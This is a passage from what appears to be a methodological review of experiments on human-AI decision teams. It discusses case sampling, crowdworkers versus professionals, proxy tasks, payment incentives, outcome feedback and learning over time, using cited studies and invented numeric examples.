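If an AI is right 84% of the time, its score on a random set of 50 cases has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so it would score between 74% and 94% on most such sets. Experimenters can choose cases that give the AI a particular score, as Bansal and colleagues did with their 50 reviews, but people working alone and human-AI teams would still do better on some sets than on others.

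Adding participants does not solve this if they all see the same cases. In the skin cancer study, the team's lead over the AI ranged from +46 points on case 2 to −72 on case 9, with a standard deviation of about 28 points across the 15 photographs. If the photographs count as a random sample, the synergy of −13.2 has a standard error of 28/√15, or about 7 points, and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −29 to +2.5. Another 15 photographs might therefore have shown no loss. An analysis that treats these 15 as the only photographs of interest, and covers only the variation from using other participants, gives a standard error of about 1.4 points if all answers are independent, which makes the loss look certain. With 5,000 participants instead of 50, the uncertainty due to the photographs would still be about 7 points.

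Researchers can treat cases as a random sample, as Clark proposed for words, by resampling both cases and participants, with repeats allowed. The spread of the results shows how much synergy might vary with other people and other cases. Another common method is a mixed-effects model, which estimates separately how much results vary between participants and between cases. Both methods assume that the cases represent a larger population, so neither can correct for hand-picked cases.

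The better remedy is to use more cases, which doesn't require longer sessions. The 50 participants in the skin cancer study made 750 judgements. If the researchers had drawn 200 photographs and shown each participant a different set of 15, every photograph would have received about four judgements. Assuming the same variation between photographs, the standard error would have fallen from about 7 points to between 2 and 3. Liu and colleagues did something similar by drawing each participant's 20 cases from a pool of 360, and they give the same reason. The drawback is that four judgements provide little information about any one photograph, so nobody could have found out that the AI led people to abandon the right answer on case 2.

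Sensitivity is hard to measure when positive cases are rare. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* (Burnside, Lin and colleagues, 2014) found that one year of data was enough to judge whether a radiologist recalled an acceptable share of women for further tests, but not whether they found enough cancers. Enriching the sample with positive cases helps, but it makes reweighted accuracy less certain. In the invented example, a team that judges 25 positive and 25 negative cases scores 86%, with a standard error of about 4.9 points. After reweighting to a prevalence of 5%, the 25 negative cases carry 95% of the weight, and the standard error rises to about 6.4 points. A study that needs both sensitivity and reweighted accuracy should include enough positive cases to measure sensitivity and many more negative ones.

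## Using crowdworkers and simplified tasks in place of professionals at work

Even a representative set of cases can give a misleading result if the wrong people judge it. Lai and colleagues found that most experiments in their survey were about high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and finance, but that experts seldom took part. Most researchers recruit crowdworkers instead, and many simplify the task so that crowdworkers can do it.

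Crowdworkers are cheap, quick to recruit and numerous, so an experimenter can randomly assign them to several conditions and still detect modest differences. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin et al., 2020) paid 200 of them $2 each for a study that took about seven minutes. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring et al., 2026) hired 227 professional radiologists at market rates. Splitting them into a separate group for each condition would have revealed only very large effects, so each radiologist worked under all four conditions. In one version of the experiment, radiologists saw the same patients repeatedly, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the case.

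Simplified tasks have a clear right answer and need little training. Srinivasan and Thomason gave lay participants school science questions, cut from four options to the right answer and the most plausible wrong one. Doctors in their study read 10 to 15 facts about an invented patient and chose among four diagnoses. But a doctor who picks from a list doesn't have to think of the right diagnosis, and a question with only two options rules out the joint discoveries that Hemmer and colleagues describe.

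### When participants predict the AI instead of deciding

Some researchers replace the decision with a proxy task, in which participants predict what the AI will answer, usually to test whether its explanations make sense to them. Buçinca and colleagues compared a proxy task with the decision it replaced. They used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients.

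In the proxy experiment, participants read the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other experiment, different people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice. The explanations in both experiments were either photographs of four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognized.

| | Proxy task (183 people) | Real decision (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
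| Trusted the AI more with similar meals | 58% | 35% |
| Preferred the AI with similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Right when the AI made an error, similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Right when the AI made an error, ingredient list | 41% | 48% |

In the proxy task, listing ingredients and showing similar meals seemed equally effective as explanations, and people preferred being shown similar meals. When people made the decision themselves, they preferred the ingredient list but caught more errors with similar meals. The preference in the proxy task happened to favour the more useful explanation, but the proxy scores did not show its advantage.

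Buçinca and colleagues attribute the difference to effort. People have to study the AI's explanation to predict its answer, but they can judge a meal without reading the explanation. When 11 other people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as the proxy group had. Asking participants to think aloud may therefore change how they use advice.

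A proxy task can't show complementarity because it doesn't measure how accurately the human or the team makes the actual decision. In the real task, people scored 46% alone, 68% with advice and 74% with explained advice. The AI alone scored 75%, so synergy was −7 and −1 points. The unaided score comes from only 18 people and is below the 50% expected from guessing. Dietitians might not show such a large gain over their unaided accuracy.

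### How less accurate participants change synergy

Replacing professionals with less accurate people changes the accuracy gap between the humans and the AI, and the effect on synergy depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose professionals score 84% and crowdworkers 70%, both settle 70% of their disagreements with the AI correctly, and their errors are independent of the AI's.

| Synergy | AI scores 84% | AI scores 70% |
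|---|---|---|
| Professionals (84%) | +5.4 | +0.3 |
| Crowdworkers (70%) | +0.3 | +8.4 |

An experiment on crowdworkers misses nearly all the synergy that professionals would achieve with the stronger AI. If it uses the weaker AI instead, it shows a large gain that professionals would not get. A researcher who tunes the AI to match crowdworkers' accuracy therefore overestimates the gain for professionals.

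Screening raises the human baseline. Srinivasan and Thomason required a university degree for the science questions. They also rejected doctors whose first answers were only about 25% accurate, the rate expected from guessing, because they might have lied about their qualifications. The remaining doctors scored 74%. Adding two impostors who score 25% to a group of 20 doctors who average 74% would lower the average to 69.5%. Removing impostors makes sense, but the same rule has to apply in every condition. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who failed questions such as what colour the sky is, which screens for attention but doesn't select directly for skill at the task.

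Skill also affects how much professionals gain. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data on the 227 radiologists. With AI advice, the share of their yes-or-no judgements that matched an expert panel rose from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.7 points less than others whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well. Those whose confidence was one standard deviation closer to their accuracy gained 0.5 points more than equally accurate radiologists.

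Andrew Caplin and colleagues asked online participants to judge whether people in photographs were over 21. AI assistance helped participants more if they were less accurate on their own, and less if they misjudged their own ability. Crowdworkers will therefore tend to show more augmentation than professionals if they are less accurate, but less if they are worse at judging their own ability.

### The same advice for tutors and lay people

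Comparing lay people with professionals on the same task, with the same AI, gives better evidence than comparing separate studies. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. The language model GPT-4, which gave the advice, was right on 88% of the full collection, but the experimenters chose cases so that it was right on 80% (16 of every 20) of those participants saw.

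The table shows the results when participants saw the AI's answer without an explanation. The accuracies on cases the AI got right are calculated from the published overall scores and error rates.

| | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| With the AI's answer | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| With the AI's answer, when it was right | 79.4% | 86.6% |
| With the AI's answer, when it was wrong | 34.0% | 24.5% |
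| Synergy | −9.7 | −5.8 |

Tutors and lay people both did worse than GPT-4, with or without explanations. Lay people followed the AI more often than tutors did, which helped them overall because it was usually right. An experiment with lay people alone would have understated the tutors' shortfall by about 4 points. If the AI had been right 88% of the time and people had responded to its advice in the same way, tutors would have fallen about 14 points short of it and lay people about 9. Tutors would have outperformed lay people only if the AI had been right less than about 57% of the time.

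The tutors' training did not make them more accurate on this task. Everyone first studied the same guidelines for good praise, and a short written response leaves out what a tutor would know about the student. The groups' average ages were 22 and 39, so expertise may not explain why they used advice differently.

Other studies suggest that lay people follow AI more readily than professionals do. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) found that non-radiologists depended more on the AI and were more vulnerable to its errors. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading advice lowered accuracy by 17.2 points for lay people on an art task and by 7.1 points for dermatology professionals on a skin task. Because the tasks differed, this comparison is only descriptive.

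When the AI was right and their own first answer was wrong, lay people in that study adopted the AI's answer 31% of the time and professionals 10%. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, lay people kept their answer 67% of the time and professionals 85%. The next table gives the resolution rates these habits would produce in different settings.

| Who is right in the disagreements | Lay people | Professionals |
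|---|---|---|
| Each in half | 49% | 48% |
| AI in three out of four | 40% | 29% |
| Human in three out of four | 58% | 66% |

Professionals and lay people are almost equally good at settling disagreements with an AI when the human and the AI are each right half the time. But replacing professionals with lay people biases the resolution rate upwards when the AI is usually right, and downwards when the human is.

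Professionals sometimes accept advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of 215 wrong answers and changed only 23 of 521 right answers to wrong ones. This is strong augmentation, but it is complementarity only if the model alone scored below 82.6% on those questions.

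Professionals also differ in how often they accept an AI's findings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied radiologists using an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of its positive findings, while others accepted nearly all. A study of five radiologists could easily include mostly one of these groups.

### Low stakes and how payment changes them

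Crowdworkers have less reason than doctors to judge AI advice carefully, because a crowdworker who misses a cancer in an experiment loses a few cents rather than possibly harming a patient. Some may accept all the advice or ignore it all. Neither strategy can produce complementarity, because the team then does only as well as the AI or the person alone. Suppose the person and the AI each score 84% alone, and attentive participants score 5.4 points higher with the AI's help. If 30% of participants accept or ignore all the advice, the average gain falls to 3.8 points.

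Carelessness can also create complementarity. Suppose attentive people score 90% alone, careless people 80%, the AI 84% and the team 88%. The team beats the careless people and the AI, but not attentive people alone. Lai and colleagues raise a related concern that, on simple recognition tasks, AI advice may only prevent mistakes that crowdworkers make through inattention.

Researchers usually try to raise the stakes with money. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which crowdworkers made decisions with AI. Base pay appears in 83 and bonuses in 52, while eight do not mention payment. Researchers rarely explained how they chose the amounts. They discussed how payment might have affected the results in only 12 papers, and how they explained the scheme to participants in only five.

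Whether it pays to copy the AI depends on the details of the payment scheme. In one study in the review, participants earned $1, plus a $5 bonus if they got more than 65% of the answers right. If an AI is right 80% of the time, copying it will usually earn such a bonus, and checking its answers adds almost nothing to a participant's expected pay.

Paying for each right answer gives participants only slightly more reason to look for the AI's mistakes. In the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, at five cents per right answer, participants would have earned $2.10 by copying the AI on all 50 reviews, while those who saw its answer and confidence averaged about $2.23. The bonus for scoring above 90% gave them a much better reason to look for mistakes.

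Some payment schemes also penalize errors, for example by paying five cents for a right answer and deducting two for a wrong one. The difference between a right and a wrong answer is then seven cents instead of five, which is still a much smaller stake than a doctor's responsibility for a patient. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study earned ten cents per right answer, so a doctor whose accuracy on 30 cases rose from 74% to 84% would have earned 30 cents more.

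Experiments have found different effects of money on behaviour. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Both task difficulty and payment affected how often people accepted wrong answers. Kaur and colleagues cite another study in which varying the stakes, at least over a small range, did not affect lay people's trust in a model. They note that such studies used different tasks and measured different outcomes. Researchers can test whether stakes matter in their own experiment by randomly assigning participants to a low or high bonus.

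### Information that only the professional has

Many simplified tasks give participants only what the AI receives, such as one image or a few facts about a defendant. This makes the comparison between participants and the AI fair, but it removes one of the main reasons to involve a professional, who may have information the AI lacks.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the value of this information. Their radiologists judged chest X-rays of past patients in four setups: the image alone, the image with the AI's predictions, the image with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The history included the doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the image. The researchers scored the answers against the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the medical conditions being judged have no definitive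 test.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their diagnostic quality on average. (Martin's small gain comes from a simpler measure that counts only yes-or-no answers.) The clinical history did improve diagnostic quality, so an experiment that left it out would have underestimated what radiologists can do at work.

Radiologists had useful information but did not combine it well with the AI's. The AI's advice helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own judgement, although both were partly based on the same X-ray. They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases are better left to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

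Removing the patient's history can lower synergy both by making doctors less accurate and by making their errors more like the AI's. Suppose doctors with the history score 84%, the same as the AI, and their errors are independent of the AI's. Without the history, they score 80% and the error correlation is 0.3. If doctors correctly settle 70% of their disagreements with the AI in both cases, synergy falls from 5.4 to 2.2 percentage points.

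The effect can be the opposite when professionals are much better than the AI. If doctors score 95% with the history and the AI scores 84%, the team does 1.6 points worse than the doctors alone, assuming independent errors and the same resolution rate. Without the history, the doctors might also score 84%. Synergy would then be as high as 5.4 points if errors stayed independent, so the experiment would show complementarity that doesn't exist at work.

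Studies that recruit professionals can still give them less information than they would have at work. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses data from dermatologists who decided from a single photograph whether a skin lesion needed a biopsy, with advice from an AI that was 83% accurate. In a clinic, they could examine the rest of the skin and ask whether the lesion had changed.

The information that only the human has also depends on what the AI is given. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) found that models that read both text and images did much worse on real consultations than on public test sets, so an experiment that uses a public set may overstate the AI's standalone accuracy. The models were more accurate when given the referring clinicians' notes, although they often relied too much on notes that were incomplete or misleading. If a hospital's AI reads these notes,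 they are not information that only its doctors have.

### Why similar averages do not show equivalence

In analyses that pool many experiments, results from crowdworkers often resemble those from other participants. Researchers can cite this to defend using crowdworkers, but failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

In the study of tutors, for example, AI advice raised accuracy by 2.0 points among tutors and 4.1 points among lay people, averaged over all forms of advice. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.341). The published test implies a 95% confidence interval ranging from lay people gaining about 2 points less than tutors to gaining about 6 points more.

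To show equivalence, researchers must decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. With a limit of 2 points, the tutor study would have needed roughly ten times as many participants, about half of them tutors, to have a good chance of showing equivalence, even if the true difference were zero.

Pooling experiments adds participants, but it can also hide biases that cancel out. In the table of professionals and crowdworkers above, using crowdworkers lowers synergy by 5.1 points with the stronger AI and raises it by 8.1 with the weaker one. Over many such experiments, these differences could average close to zero even if every experiment were misleading about professionals. Pooled experiments also differ in their tasks and AIs. Many of those with professionals use simplified tasks, so they don't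 show how professionals perform with all the information they have at work.

### Predicting the direction of the bias

Before replacing professionals with other participants, a researcher can list what the professionals have that the participants will lack, note whether the AI has it, and predict how its absence will change synergy. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example has a fracture program about as accurate as the hospital's doctors, and tests it on medical students who work in a quiet room and see only the wrist X-rays.

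| What the doctors have | Does the program have it? | Likely effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's account of the injury and where it hurts | No | Understates synergy, because students can't use it to correct the program |
| Years of reading X-rays | It has learned from many X-rays | Understates synergy, because students fall behind the program |
| Earlier X-rays of the same wrist | Only if the hospital supplies them | Understates synergy if the program doesn't receive them |
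| Responsibility for the patient | No | Understates synergy if students accept or ignore all the advice |
| Other patients waiting | It doesn't affect the program | Overstates synergy, because students have more time to check the advice |

If the doctors were far more accurate than the program, the first three effects could reverse, because the students, being less accurate, would be closer to the program's level. The researcher should therefore estimate the accuracy gap between doctors and program at work before filling in the last column.

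A study of students can support a cautious claim about doctors when all the important effects are in the same direction. If the absence of each missing item should lower synergy and the students still show complementarity, doctors probably would too. When the effects conflict, as they do here, the researcher can test the most important one directly by having each participant work both with and without the missing information, as Agarwal and colleagues did with the clinical history.

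## Telling participants the right answers or withholding them

Even professionals with all their usual information can't know how far to trust a new AI until they see which of its answers were right. Experimenters can show them by giving outcome feedback, but few do. Berger and colleagues reviewed 74 papers and found that only 10 included a condition with outcome feedback. They also cite a count by Lai and colleagues, who found it in 6 of 124 studies.

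### What people can learn from the right answers

Feedback can teach participants how accurate they are, how accurate the AI is, and which cues mark the cases the AI gets wrong. Only learning the cues can produce complementarity. In the earlier set of 100 cases, the AI alone scores 91, with 21 cases that only the AI gets right and 7 that only the human gets right. A participant who learns that the AI is usually right when the two disagree can score 91 by always following it. If she also learns a cue, such as sarcasm in a review, that appears only in four of the seven cases she alone gets right, she can score 95 by keeping her own answer in those four.

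A typical session of 30 cases gives participants little chance to learn any of this. If both partners are 84% accurate and their errors are independent, they disagree on only about eight cases. The AI is right in half of such disagreements on average, but with eight cases the standard error is about 18 percentage points, so a participant could easily mistake it for an AI that is right in three-quarters of them. Cues can take even longer to learn. If the AI in the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues had really been 90% accurate, participants would have seen a case from each of its two weak groups about once in 30 cases.

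Feedback may therefore improve people's general level of reliance without teaching them when to overrule the AI. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every case, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* compares their participants with an ideal decision-maker. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this accounted for little of their shortfall. The other main cause the framework considers is failing to distinguish cases that call for different decisions.

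### When the truth arrives late, selectively or never

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, call a learning environment kind if the setting where people acquire information closely matches the setting where they apply it, and wicked if it does not. Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, repeats two of Hogarth's examples. A meteorologist works in a kind environment because she soon receives accurate feedback on her forecasts. An emergency room physician works in a wicked one, where feedback is absent or biased.

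People who take everyday advice are often in the physician's position. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that people may wait a long time to learn whether financial or dietary advice was good. The outcome of a job application depends on so many other things that it reveals little about the advice. Some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer.

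People may also learn the truth about only some cases, depending on what was decided. Doctors usually take a biopsy only if a scan looks suspicious, and a bank has no repayment record for someone it refused. In the invented example below, doctors biopsy every patient whose scan the AI flags and nobody else, and a bank lends only to applicants the AI approves. Each AI judges 1,000 cases.

| | Cases with a known outcome | AI's accuracy on those cases | AI's accuracy on all cases | Hidden errors |
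|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer scans | 160 | 44% | 88% | 30 missed cancers |
| Loans | 800 | 90% | 80% | 120 refused applicants who would have repaid |

The doctors see 90 false alarms and none of the missed cancers, so they may start to dismiss the AI's warnings when they should be checking the scans it calls clear. The AI looks better to the loan officers than it is, because nothing shows them that it refuses too many people. Some missed cancers will be discovered later, but by then the doctors may not remember what the AI advised. An experiment that reveals every answer immediately would teach both groups things they could not learn at work.

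### What studies with feedback found

Berger and colleagues reanalyzed the pooled data and compared synergy in studies with and without feedback. The 10 studies with feedback supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes, nearly all from conditions that gave feedback after every case. The table shows the average synergy in units of Hedges' g. Given the data and the model, the true average has a 95% probability of lying in the credible interval.

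| Conditions | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback and AI explanations | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| With AI explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Only the last interval excludes zero. The analysis therefore gives good evidence of a loss when people get explanations without feedback, but does not establish complementarity when they get both. The model directly estimates the difference between conditions with and without feedback at 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. If individual accuracy varies by about 9 points, as it did on the beer reviews, that is about 3 points. Among conditions with explanations, the estimated difference is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Among those without explanations, feedback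 made no clear difference.

Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people check how reliable the AI is. For example, an explanation might show that the AI relied on the word "bitter" in a beer review. Participants who then see the right answer can learn whether to trust that kind of reasoning. Without the answer, the explanation may only make the advice more persuasive.

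But the analysis is correlational, because no study in the set varied feedback itself. The paper lists only four studies that used both feedback and explanations, so all 24 effect sizes in the third row come from at most four studies. One is the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where people and the AI were matched in accuracy, which already made complementarity easier to reach. That experiment also accounts for 36 of the effect sizes in the list of studies with feedback, although the listed numbers add up to 68 instead of 98.

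Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adding one of the other study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered. The direction of the effects stayed the same. This makes it less likely that any one of those characteristics explains the result, but ten studies are too few to separate the effect of feedback from everything else that distinguishes those studies.

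Feedback may be more useful than it looks in most studies, because they report average accuracy over the whole session, including the early cases, before participants have learned much. Suppose both partners are 84% accurate with independent errors, and feedback steadily raises the team's resolution rate from 50% to 80% over the session. Synergy would average about 4 points but reach about 8 by the end. Only three of the ten studies with feedback examined how people's use of the AI changed from case to case.

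### Experiments that varied feedback

Experiments that randomly assign feedback give better evidence of its effect. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments, with 1,511 online participants in total. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event. For each couple, they estimated how likely the two were to want a second date, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some participants learned what the couple had decided before moving on to the next one. The researchers also varied whether the AI's estimate came with an explanation.

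Both experiments measured trust by how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the AI's. Feedback increased trust by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in each. It reduced participants' errors by about half that amount in the first experiment and had no statistically significant effect on them in the second. The AI was more accurate than people on average, so the increase in trust should have reduced errors more than it did.

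Feedback also made people's reactions more extreme. The share of revisions that went past the AI's estimate rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. When following the AI had just made their answer worse, participants trusted it less on the next couple of answers. But this AI was right about 79% of the time in testing, so it will be wrong on roughly one case in five, and a single error is a poor reason to abandon it.

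Ahn and colleagues found no sign that feedback worked better when combined with explanations. This counts against the pattern in the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues but does not refute it, because the experiments measured trust and error, not synergy, and participants had only ten scored couples from which to learn how useful the explanations were.

Jones and colleagues tested whether people need feedback to recognize an unreliable AI. Psychology students first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had told which answer to defend. In one experiment, the model defended either the right answer in all of the first four conversations or the wrong answer in all four. The fifth was about the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always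 defended the wrong answer. The table shows how many students gave up their right answer.

| The model's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no statistically significant difference. Students who received feedback learned to distrust a model that had always been wrong, but they also became much more likely to accept the first error from a model that had always been right. Feedback can therefore improve or harm decisions, depending on whether the AI's past accuracy predicts its accuracy on the next case. The results were similar but weaker when the model stated an answer without discussing it.

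Students could sometimes spot bad advice without feedback. In two earlier experiments, on questions where students had been very confident, the model persuaded them 84% of the time when it first disagreed with them and was right, but only 57% of the time when it was wrong. On questions where they were least confident, it was as persuasive when wrong as when right. People may need feedback most on the questions they know least about. These experiments measured persuasion and did not compare the students with the model working alone, so they do not show whether feedback would create complementarity.

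People who get no feedback look for other signs of accuracy. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) ran three randomized experiments on how people decide whether to rely on a model when they know little about its performance. Participants based this decision on how often the model agreed with them, particularly on cases where they were confident. The effect of agreement changed once they received information about the model's overall performance.

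Agreement with an AI is a misleading sign of its accuracy if people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose someone is 84% accurate on yes-or-no questions. An AI that is 95% accurate and makes independent errors will agree with her on about 81% of cases. So will an AI that is only 84% accurate if its errors have a correlation of 0.3 with hers. Without feedback, she can't tell from agreement which AI is more accurate.

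People can also learn from the AI's own output. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely a white blood cell was to be a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer. All received the right answer after each of the first 100 images, so the study did not vary outcome feedback. For the next 100 images, they saw an AI's prediction after making their own judgement. The AI was 94% accurate, but its probabilities were more cautious than its accuracy warranted. One group saw these original probabilities, another saw corrected ones that were usually close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the AI's answer.

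In a final test without the AI or feedback, all three groups were 3 to 4 points more accurate than before, with no clear difference between them. Only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities was better calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Its calibration error fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect. This group had learned to be less certain in general, but showed little sign of having learned which cells to doubt more. Such general caution can help people judge their own reliability, but it does not help them decide which of the AI's answers to reject.

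The study did not measure how well people and the AI did together, but its findings matter for experiments that do. If participants work with an AI first and alone afterwards, their score alone may include what they learned from the AI. To measure how well people do without the AI, researchers need a group that has never seen it.

### When a loss is evidence of human bias

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can conclude that people rely on AI advice badly only if participants had enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best decision. Researchers often draw this conclusion when a team does worse than the AI. But a participant who follows an AI's wrong answer may have made the best choice given what the experimenter told her, just as someone who takes an umbrella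 because rain is likely has not made a bad decision if the day stays dry.

Their example is an invented study in which people decide whether to book flights that may be delayed. Participants know that the AI is 80% accurate and see its confidence in each prediction, but they don't know how common delays are, receive no feedback, and aren't told exactly what the confidence figure means. If participants often follow wrong advice, the researchers can't call it overreliance, because even a rational person could not have worked out when to follow the AI.

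Hullman and colleagues applied this standard to 46 studies from the survey by Lai and colleagues. The standard was relevant to 39 of them, all of which had drawn conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Of these 39, seven gave participants enough information in every condition, three did so in only some conditions, and 25 did not. The remaining four papers gave too little detail to tell.

Under this argument, a team that scores 5 points below the AI still has negative synergy, whatever its members knew. A hospital that gives its doctors equally little information may suffer the same loss. But the researchers can't blame the doctors' judgement, because the doctors may not have been able to know enough to decide well. Hullman and colleagues also accept that a randomized experiment that doesn't meet their standard can still show that one condition leads to better decisions than another.

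Outcome feedback can supply the missing information, but Hullman and colleagues note that people learn little from any single case, so they need feedback on many. Researchers can inform participants faster by telling them how common each outcome is or by showing them solved examples before the main task. This information also has to be true. Otherwise, feedback will contradict the instructions, and it will be unclear what a rational participant should believe.

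Participants also need to know how researchers will score their answers. Hullman and colleagues found that only 7 of the 39 studies used the same scoring rule to pay people and to analyse their decisions. In the speed-dating experiments, Ahn and colleagues paid participants according to squared error but mainly analysed absolute error. If a couple has a 70% chance of wanting a second date, an estimate of 70% earns the most on average, but an estimate of 100% has the smallest average absolute error. Participants who maximised their pay would therefore look less accurate in the main analysis than they could have. The researchers also measured squared error as a check.

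### Deciding how much feedback to give

A gain that appears only with feedback may show what people can achieve once they have a fair chance to learn, as Berger and colleagues believe. Or the experiment may have taught people a skill that they could never acquire or maintain at work. The randomized experiments do not settle which is true, because they show that feedback changes how much people trust AI but not that it reliably creates complementarity.

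The right reading depends partly on whether the skill lasts after feedback stops. Researchers can test this with three groups: one that never gets feedback, one that gets it only during training, and one that gets it throughout. If the second group does as well as the third in the main task, a workplace without feedback could benefit from a training course based on old cases with known answers. If the second group does no better than the first, the workplace would need to keep supplying feedback.

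To support a claim about deployment, the experimenter should give participants the same feedback people get in the target setting, including its delays and gaps. If doctors learn the truth only about scans they call suspicious, participants should too. If doctors learn it weeks later, the experimenter should not reveal it after each case in a single session. To show that complementarity is possible, the experimenter can give full feedback, as long as they say that the result depends on it.

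If it is unclear whether people in the target setting get feedback, or if managers there could change this, the experimenter should run the study both with and without feedback and report the difference. People who work alone need the same feedback as the teams, because they also learn the task from seeing the right answers. In this invented example, the AI scores 84% and never changes.

| | People alone | Team | Synergy |
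|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 80% | 85% | +1 |
| With feedback | 88% | 90% | +2 |

Feedback raises the team's accuracy by 5 points but raises its synergy by only 1 point. A researcher who gave feedback only to the teams would compare their 90% with the AI's 84% and report a synergy of 6 points, three times the true figure.

Running both versions also requires more participants. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of about 9 points, a study needs about 140 participants in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between teams with and without feedback.

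In the earlier hospital example, the night doctors might finish their shifts before follow-up shows which wrists were broken. In that case, the main study should not tell them the right answers. If the hospital is considering sending each doctor a monthly list of misread X-rays, it can send the list to a random half of the doctors in both the assisted and unassisted groups. Comparing doctors who receive the list with those who don't would show how much it adds to their unassisted accuracy and to synergy.

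## Running one short session or following people for months

A hospital that buys a fracture program will use it for years, but the typical experiment in the review by Berger and colleagues lasted one session, and the median number of cases was 30. Longer trials often don't address how people's behaviour changes as they keep using an algorithm either. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice did so.

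One session shows how people respond to an AI they have just started using. After a month, they might do better or worse with it. They may learn where the AI is weak and settle into a routine, such as judging each case before looking at the advice. Both would raise synergy. But they may also stop checking advice that is nearly always right, lose skills they no longer practise, or keep habits that suited an earlier version of the AI.

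### What 30 cases can miss

Suppose a person and an AI each score 84% and make independent errors, so they disagree on 26.9% of cases. At first the team settles these disagreements no better than a coin toss would, but practice raises its resolution rate towards 0.70. After n cases,

resolution rate = 0.50 + 0.20 × (1 − e^(−n/50))

where e is about 2.718. Half of the improvement takes about 35 cases, and 90% of it takes 115. Over the first 30 cases, the average synergy is 1.3 points. It eventually reaches 5.4 points, so a researcher who reports the session average would understate what the team can achieve by a factor of four.

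Berger and colleagues obtained case-by-case data for three studies and found that participants learned over time to side with an AI more accurate than they were, but only if they had informative signals to learn from.

The first cases can also be misleading because the AI is new to participants. Some people may check an unfamiliar tool's answers with unusual care, while others may accept everything to see what happens. Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical of its later advice. In a session of 30 cases, an error on the second case can affect most of the data. Someone who uses the AI for a year sees so many cases that one early error won't matter much. Novelty can therefore raise or lower the synergy that a short study finds.

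### When skill declines slowly

A short study can also overstate the benefit. Suppose the person in the example handles 300 cases a month with the AI and, for lack of practice, loses one percentage point of unaided accuracy every month, while the AI's accuracy stays at 84%. The rate of decline is invented and probably too fast, but it makes the effect easy to see.

| | Resolution rate | Person without the AI | Team | Synergy |
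|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.50 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 0.0 |
| After 30 cases | 0.59 | 83.9% | 86.4% | +2.4 |
| After 1 month | 0.70 | 83.0% | 89.0% | +5.0 |
| After 6 months | 0.70 | 78.0% | 87.2% | +3.2 |
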